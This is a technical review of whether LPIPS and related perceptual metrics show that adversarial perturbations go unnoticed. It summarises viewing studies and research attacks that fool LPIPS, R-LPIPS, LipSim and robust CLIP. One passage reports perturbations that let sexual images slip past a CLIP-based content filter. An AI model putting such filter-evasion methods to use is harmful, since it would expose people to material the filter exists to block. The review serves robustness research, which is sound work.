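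The 92% who accepted a budget of 0.05 may include many people who saw the change and didn't mind. Some of the others may have refused for reasons unrelated to visibility, such as distrust of the software. A few pairs of identical pictures would have shown how many people refuse when the pictures don't differ.

The paper describes the perturbations as "barely perceptible" in its abstract and as "unnoticeable to human eye" in the caption of one illustration. In the survey, artists comparing the two versions rarely considered the change at 0.05 bad enough to keep the picture offline, but the survey does not directly support either description.

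*Nightshade* reports a study in which 185 participants each rated how accurately prompts described 20 images made by generators trained on perturbed pictures. The ratings measure whether the attack works, but they can't show whether people notice a perturbation at the paper's LPIPS budget of 0.07. The paper says it follows earlier work in using this budget.

### Viewing tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have used many designs, and their headline figures are often not comparable. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* includes a test in which people judged single images. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) perturbs photographs of faces so that others can't train a generator on them. *IAP* (2025) confines the perturbation to a small patch and takes visibility into account when positioning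 it. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested six attacks with no limit on pixel change. Three alter colours and three use diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators.

| Study | Viewers | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* | Ten groups | Label 50 single images, half of them perturbed, as clean or perturbed | Labelled 42% of perturbed images as perturbed at a budget of 16, and 27.4% at 8 |
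| *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* | 26 volunteers | Compare the original and perturbed face side by side; pick the perturbed one or answer "the same" | Paper reports no perceptible difference at a budget of 4 |
| *IAP* | 28 people with a machine-learning background | Compare 20 pairs side by side; pick the adversarial image, or say that both look clean or both look adversarial | Picked correctly for 4.2% of *IAP*'s patches and 94.5% of another method's |
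| Fazlija and colleagues | 346 people recruited online | Rate single images from "definitely modified" to "definitely real" | None of the six attacks passed as imperceptible |

The 42% detection rate in the first row can't be interpreted without the false alarm rate, which is the share of clean images that viewers labelled as perturbed. If that was also 42%, viewers couldn't tell perturbed images from clean ones. If it was only 5%, they noticed the change in almost 40% of the perturbed images. At the smaller budget, viewers detected fewer perturbed images and mislabelled more clean ones, as we would expect if the changes were harder to see and people guessed more.

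The two side-by-side tests let viewers say the images looked the same. As in the listening tests, this probably makes cautious people miss changes they could have picked out in a forced choice. The 4.2% for *IAP* is below the 50% that guessing between two images would give, so viewers were mostly choosing "both clean". The very visible patches of the other method may have encouraged this, since an image with a faint change looks cleaner after one with an obvious change. Even so, the gap between 4.2% and 94.5% is too large for caution alone to explain.

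Fazlija and colleagues used a stricter test of imperceptibility, called an equivalence test. An attack passes only if the data show that the average ratings of clean and perturbed images differ by less than 0.2 on a scale from −2 to 2. They chose 0.2 because the average rating of clean images varied by about that much in simulated samples of participants. Many other studies count an attack as successful if they fail to find a difference between clean and perturbed images.

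Each person in that study rated 50 clean and 50 perturbed images, and rarely if ever saw both versions of the same photograph. Participants first had to pass a colour blindness test and pick out the edited image in at least five of six practice pairs. The practice made them more alert than someone scrolling through a website. The attacks had to fool a classifier trained to resist small pixel changes, which required larger changes than fooling an ordinary classifier would have.

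One of the six, a recolouring attack called cAdv, had done much better in an earlier study that asked about preference. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), people chose between clean and adversarial images, and a score of 0.5 means no preference. With large colour changes, cAdv's score fell only from 0.476 to 0.437. The score for a pixel-noise attack with a similar maximum change, about a third of the full range, fell from 0.497 to 0.332. People may have liked a recoloured picture nearly as much as the original while suspecting it had been edited, so a high preference score is weak evidence that a change goes unnoticed.

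### Whether people notice 0.08 on a photograph

Many people would probably miss a change that scores 0.08 on LPIPS in a detailed photograph if they saw it briefly and had no reason to be suspicious. The study by Laidlaw and colleagues suggests this, because few people noticed changes at its weakest LPIPS limit, although its scale is only roughly comparable. The Glaze survey is also consistent with this, but 0.08 is above the budget of 0.05 that artists accepted and well below the clearly visible 0.2. Neither result supports a general rule that changes up to 0.08 are unnoticeable.

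How noticeable a change is depends heavily on the content of the picture. Fine texture hides noise, much as a loud sound hides a faint one nearby in frequency. A few extra specks go unnoticed in gravel, foliage or fur but are easy to see in a clear sky or on the white background of a line drawing. Noise is hardest to hide in flat areas of a single colour because they have no other detail to mask it.

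LPIPS may capture part of this effect. It compares the proportions of features in a network, and a flat area produces weak features, so a little noise can change their proportions considerably. But averaging over the picture can hide a local change, just as averaging over a spectrogram can hide a short sound. Anyone would notice a smudge covering a tenth of a white page, but it could have a local distance of 0.8 and an average of only 0.08 if the rest of the page is unchanged. Faint grain spread over a photograph of a forest could give the same average and might go unnoticed.

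Viewing conditions also affect the answer, and LPIPS can't take them into account because a program computes it from the files:

- **Screen and distance.** On a desktop monitor with 110 pixels per inch, seen from 60 centimetres, one pixel covers about 1.3 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree). On a phone with 460 pixels per inch, held at 30 centimetres, it covers about 0.6. A person with normal eyesight can make out details of about one arcminute, so noise that is visible on the monitor may blend together on the phone. Zooming in brings it back.
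- **Time.** Laidlaw and colleagues showed each image for one second. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) describes a test that shows each face for two seconds, then gives people ten seconds to rate its artefacts. An artist checking a picture before posting it can look for minutes.
- **Access to the original.** Somebody who flips directly between two versions sees the changed areas flicker. The quarter-second blank in the same/different tests removes that cue, so those tests probably underestimate what a determined person would find.

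LPIPS could be calibrated against the changes people notice in photographs. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a suitable survey, in which each person judges ten photographs in five versions, one clean and four with perturbation budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 out of 255. Computing LPIPS for every image would show how the share of people who notice a change rises with the score. Researchers would need separate results for flat, drawn and textured pictures, since a single curve would average over the differences between them.

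### Why the answer doesn't carry over to sound

Even a well-calibrated LPIPS threshold for photographs would only describe what people see, but Hussain and colleagues applied LPIPS to spectrograms, which their model's users would never look at. A difference that is faint in a spectrogram can be obvious in the audio, because the spectrogram's brightness scale has no fixed relation to hearing.

Suppose a spectrogram covers 80 dB with 255 steps of brightness. Raising a steady sound by 1 dB then brightens its cells by about three steps. In the study by Laidlaw and colleagues, viewers called only 11% of photographs different when no pixel changed by more than four steps, and they called 4.1% of identical pairs different. But attentive listeners can detect a change of about 1 dB. Adding an unrelated sound as strong as the original in every cell raises the level by about 3 dB, or ten steps. That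 might only make the picture look slightly paler, while a listener could hear a second sound throughout.

A change can also be easy to see in a spectrogram but hard to hear. Raising a hiss in a silent passage from 80 to 60 dB below the loudest moment brightens the matching cells by about 64 steps, which a viewer would see at once. If the loudest moment plays at the volume of ordinary conversation, the hiss is close to the limit of hearing, and the noise of a quiet room would cover it.

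## Experiments that fool LPIPS itself

Viewing tests show how LPIPS behaves on the changes that researchers happened to choose. Other researchers have deliberately searched for images that LPIPS gets wrong. These errors are either false alarms, where LPIPS is large although nobody can see the change, or misses, where LPIPS is small although people see the change easily.

Misses matter more than false alarms when a researcher cites a low LPIPS score as proof that people won't notice an attack. A miss is a noticeable change with a low score, so it is a direct counterexample to that reasoning. A false alarm only makes a hidden attack look more visible than it is. False alarms matter more to someone running a copyright filter, because an uploader could add an invisible change that makes a copied picture score as a different one. Most of the published experiments look for false alarms.

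### Tiny changes that reverse a ranking

*Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) used the 12,227 forced-choice examples in the BAPPS test set on which all five people had agreed. LPIPS with AlexNet matched their choice in 11,303. A program then slightly changed the patch that LPIPS had ranked closer to the reference, to try to make it rank as the farther one. If the change is invisible, people would still choose the same patch, so a reversed ranking is a false alarm.

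The table shows the share of rankings reversed, counting only examples where the metric's ranking had matched people's. DISTS compares structure and texture, and WaDIQaM-FR is another neural-network metric.

| Metric | All pixels, by at most 3.8 out of 255 | All pixels, by at most 6.4 out of 255 | One pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 78% | 64% | 82% |
| LPIPS with VGG | 88% | 77% | 66% |
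| WaDIQaM-FR | almost 100% | 87% | 31% |
| SSIM | 54% | 70% | 18% |
| Pixel distance (L2) | 24% | 39% | 43% |
| DISTS | 21% | 27% | 67% |

The smaller limit sometimes reversed more rankings because the search within it was more thorough. The program also worked on larger images, reversing 99.7% of the rankings by LPIPS with AlexNet on another collection, where the pictures were 768 by 768 pixels.

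These reversals required substantial changes in the LPIPS score. In the examples where LPIPS with AlexNet agreed with people, the two distances differed by 0.169 on average, so many of the tiny image changes probably shifted the score by 0.08 or more.

Ghildyal and Liu did not run a viewing test to check that their changes were invisible. They limited the size of the changes, measured the average difference between the pixels, and inspected the results themselves. The viewing test by Laidlaw and colleagues supports their judgment for the first column, since few viewers noticed changes of up to 4 out of 255. Ghildyal and Liu also added their changes to patches that were already distorted, which probably made the changes harder to see.

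The single-pixel changes are more doubtful. In Ghildyal and Liu's printed example, the root-mean-square difference over the patch is 1.38. If the patch is 64 by 64 pixels, the altered pixel must have changed by about 88 steps out of 255 in each colour. A viewer might well see such a speck in a plain area of the picture.

Even without an attacker, a small misalignment can cause false alarms. *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (2022) gives an example in which one image in a comparison moved by a single pixel. None of the participants changed their choice, but the rankings from LPIPS and MS-SSIM reversed. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) measured the effect on all of BAPPS by shifting the original patches. On the same/different test, a two-pixel shift lowered the score of standard LPIPS by about 3 points and the scores of two older metrics by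 about 18. On the forced-choice test, LPIPS lost less than one point even with a five-pixel shift. The paper's proposed metric lost less than one point on both tests with a two-pixel shift.

### R-LPIPS and the cost of resisting false alarms

In *R-LPIPS* (2023), Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues searched for changes of at most 0.05 per pixel value that would maximize LPIPS. Nearly all their test photographs then had an LPIPS above 0.5, more than six times the attack study's limit of 0.08.

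They describe changes of this size as nearly imperceptible but didn't show them to viewers. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.05 is almost 13 steps out of 255, and viewers in the study by Laidlaw and colleagues often noticed changes of up to 8 steps. If the values run from −1 to 1, the same change is about 6 steps and much harder to see. Some of the alarms counted as false may therefore be correct, although a score above 0.5 still seems far too high for such faint changes.

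Ghazanfari and colleagues take 0.5 as the point above which people can see a difference, citing Laidlaw and colleagues. But the distances in that study are on a different scale from standard LPIPS.

R-LPIPS is a defence that uses adversarial training. Training fits the LPIPS weights to people's choices while adding small adversarial changes to one of the two patches, so the metric must match those choices despite the changes. It leaves AlexNet's own filters unchanged. The table shows how often each metric agreed with people on BAPPS. In the attacked rows, an attack changed the pixel values of one patch by up to 8 out of 255.

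| Test | LPIPS | R-LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distortions | 74.6% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary distortions, attacked | 64.2% | 66.3% |
| Average of six test sets | 69.8% | 69.2% |
| Average of six test sets, attacked | 59.9% | 62.4% |

On average, R-LPIPS gained 2.4 points under attack and lost 0.6 points without one. Almost all of the loss came from the ordinary distortions, where R-LPIPS lost 3.6 points. These include added noise, the distortion most similar to an attack that adds something to a file.

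R-LPIPS did much better on the photographs that had pushed LPIPS above 0.5, giving them very small distances. When the search targeted R-LPIPS itself, the distances grew but stayed well below 0.5. However, a metric that gave every pair of images a distance of zero would also pass this test perfectly. Its agreement with human judgments shows that R-LPIPS is more informative than that, but the paper doesn't test whether R-LPIPS now gives small distances to some visible changes.

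### A proven limit on how far the distance can move

Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, built a metric with a mathematical guarantee. Its network is designed so that the features of two images can never be further apart than the images themselves. Each list of features also has length 1, and the distance d between two images is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their lists. It follows that

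|d(x, y) − d(x + δ, y)| ≤ ‖δ‖,

where x and y are images, δ is a change to x, and ‖δ‖ is its L2 norm. A very small change therefore can't raise or lower the distance by much, whatever method an attacker uses.

The guarantee is useful only for very small changes. Altering every colour value of a 64-by-64-pixel picture by one step out of 255 gives ‖δ‖ = √12,288 / 255, or about 0.43, so the distance could move by up to 0.43. With eight steps the limit is about 3.5, which has no effect because the distance can't exceed 2.

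Ghazanfari and colleagues trained LipSim to imitate DreamSim, a metric that combines three large image networks, and compared the two on NIGHTS, a collection of people's choices between similar pictures. DreamSim agreed with people 96.2% of the time and LipSim 85.6%. After an attack with an L2 norm of at most 2, DreamSim's agreement fell to 0.9% and LipSim's to 72.2%. For one version of LipSim, the researchers proved that 23.5% of its choices were correct and could not be altered by any change with a norm up to 0.42.

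They also tested for false alarms by searching for changes to 500 photographs, each with a norm of at most 1, that altered DreamSim's features as much as possible. The average DreamSim distance from the original rose to about 0.6, similar to the distance between visibly different pictures. When the search targeted LipSim instead, LipSim's distances stayed close to zero.

The bound does little to prevent misses. It stops a tiny extra change from hiding a large difference that the metric has already detected, but it doesn't require the metric to assign a large distance to visible differences.

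### Visible changes with small scores

Ghildyal and Liu also ran their test in reverse, slightly changing the patch that people had unanimously judged less similar to the original. In 59.9% of the examples where LPIPS with AlexNet had agreed with people, it then ranked the changed patch as closer to the original. The patch still had the worse distortion but received a smaller distance than the better patch, so this is a miss in relative terms. They don't report how many of these distances were below a fixed value such as 0.08.

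Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019) provide stronger evidence of misses in *E-LPIPS*, which tests for both failures on the same metrics. To find misses, they made a slightly noisy copy of each of 30 photographs and computed its LPIPS from the original. A program then looked for an image that resembled a completely different photograph but had an LPIPS from the original no higher than the noisy copy's. To find false alarms, the program raised LPIPS as far as it could while changing the pixels only slightly.

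| Test | LPIPS with VGG | LPIPS with SqueezeNet | E-LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses: pixel distance from the original, relative to the noisy copy's | 16.2 times | 15.2 times | 3.0 times |
| False alarms: score, relative to the average between different photographs | 3.12 times | 1.74 times | 0.63 times |

The first row shows that an image could have the same LPIPS score as a slightly noisy copy of the original while being about 16 times as far from the original in pixel distance. Kettunen and colleagues describe such images as wildly different from the original. They didn't test this with viewers, but the change is obvious because one photograph has partly turned into another. In the second row, a faint change received three times the LPIPS score of two unrelated photographs.

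They attribute both failures to LPIPS's uneven response to image changes. For a small change v, LPIPS is approximately ½vᵀHv, where the matrix H describes the score's sensitivity to each pattern of pixel changes. In small test images, the most sensitive pattern raised LPIPS about 112 million times as much as the least sensitive pattern of the same size. The score grows with the square of the change, so the least sensitive pattern could be about 10,600 times as large and still give the same score, as long as the approximation holds. People are also insensitive to some patterns, such as very fine noise, so this ratio alone doesn't prove that LPIPS misses visible changes, but it shows how widely a program can search for them while keeping the score low.

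E-LPIPS reduces the problem by applying the same random shift, flip, change of brightness, reordering of colours or reduction in size to both images, computing LPIPS, and averaging the results over many such changes. An image that exploits a weakness under one transformation usually fails under others. With these transformations, the ratio between the most and least sensitive patterns fell to about 25,600. E-LPIPS agreed with people 69.2% of the time, compared with 68.7% and 70.1% for the two ordinary versions of LPIPS, so the defence did not clearly reduce agreement.

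E-LPIPS doesn't resist every attack. Ghildyal and Liu later reversed rankings by LPIPS with AlexNet by warping images slightly, then tested the same images on other metrics. The warps reversed 21% of the rankings by E-LPIPS but only 6% of those by LPIPS with VGG. E-LPIPS might also need changes before use on spectrograms, because some of its transformations swap the horizontal and vertical axes, which would swap time and pitch.

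### Metrics built from robust vision models

More recent metrics begin with a network that already resists small changes. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) further trained CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, so that small changes to a picture would no longer mislead it. They then measured the similarity of two pictures by the angle between their feature vectors.

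The table shows agreement with people on NIGHTS before and after a program changed the original picture by up to 4 out of 255. Guessing would give 50% agreement.

| Metric | No attack | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% |
| Ordinary CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% |
| LipSim, most robust version | 85.1% | 32.8% |
| Robust CLIP | 92.3% | 81.9% |

Robust training usually makes a network less accurate on unaltered images, but here it improved agreement with people. Croce and colleagues suggest that the training makes CLIP rely less on patterns that mean nothing to people.

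This test does not distinguish between the two failures. The program changed the original, which both comparisons share, so a ranking could reverse because the distance to the more similar picture rose or because the distance to the less similar one fell. The differences in NIGHTS, such as pose, colour and the number of objects, are also easy for people to see. On BAPPS, whose patches differ in fine detail, robust CLIP's agreement fell from 74.1% to 26.8% under attack. Robust CLIP may therefore be less reliable for changes that people can barely notice.

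Two other experiments in the paper test for misses. In the first, a filter for sexual images gives each picture the label of the most similar picture in a labelled collection. A program changed the pixel values of sexual images by up to 8 out of 255 to make the images resemble harmless ones in the metric's features. The share of sexual images that the filter caught fell from 91.6% to 4.2% with ordinary CLIP, and from 92.2% to 75.0% with a robust CLIP.

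In the second experiment, a program started with a plain grey picture and changed it until its features matched those of a photograph. With ordinary CLIP, the result looked like noise, although the metric rated it as very similar to the photograph. With robust CLIP, the result contained recognisable content from the photograph. The paper shows examples and doesn't measure how often this happens, but the contrast suggests that robust training can reduce misses as well as false alarms.

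### When an attack optimises the score it reports

If an attack searches for perturbations with low LPIPS, a low score is partly a result of that search. Suppose 1,000 perturbations all fool a model and are equally visible, but their LPIPS scores vary because the metric is imperfect, with a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A perturbation picked at random would score below 0.08 less than 1% of the time. An attacker who keeps the lowest-scoring one would typically report about 0.04, even though it is as visible as the rest.

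A program that follows the metric's own sensitivities can find such errors much more efficiently than one that picks images at random. Kettunen and colleagues found extreme examples, but their program was designed to make the picture look different, whereas an ordinary attacker only wants the model to fail. In the viewing test by Laidlaw and colleagues, viewers rarely noticed the two LPIPS-limited attacks at the lowest limit. Optimising against LPIPS therefore doesn't always produce visible changes, but it's impossible to tell from the score when it has.

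This problem doesn't apply directly to the audio attacks by Hussain and colleagues. Neither their six objectives nor the combination of all six includes LPIPS or SI-SNR. The perturbation budget is the only limit on the added sound, and they used the two metrics to describe the results. Because the search didn't reward perturbations for exploiting weaknesses in LPIPS, their LPIPS value of 0.08 is more trustworthy than the same value from an attack designed to reach it. Their LPIPS scores might even overstate how noticeable the changes are, since changes that mislead one network sometimes disturb another and could disturb the one LPIPS uses. The experiments with photographs can't show whether this happens with spectrograms.

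If other researchers adopt 0.08 as a standard, attackers will have a reason to add LPIPS to their objectives. Fooling LPIPS may be harder with spectrograms, because neighbouring time slices overlap and not every image corresponds to a possible sound. A second metric that the attack didn't optimise would be a useful check, but it should work differently from LPIPS. When Ghildyal and Liu combined warps with small pixel changes to mislead LPIPS with AlexNet, the same images reversed 43% of the rankings by LPIPS with VGG and only 12% of those by pixel distance.
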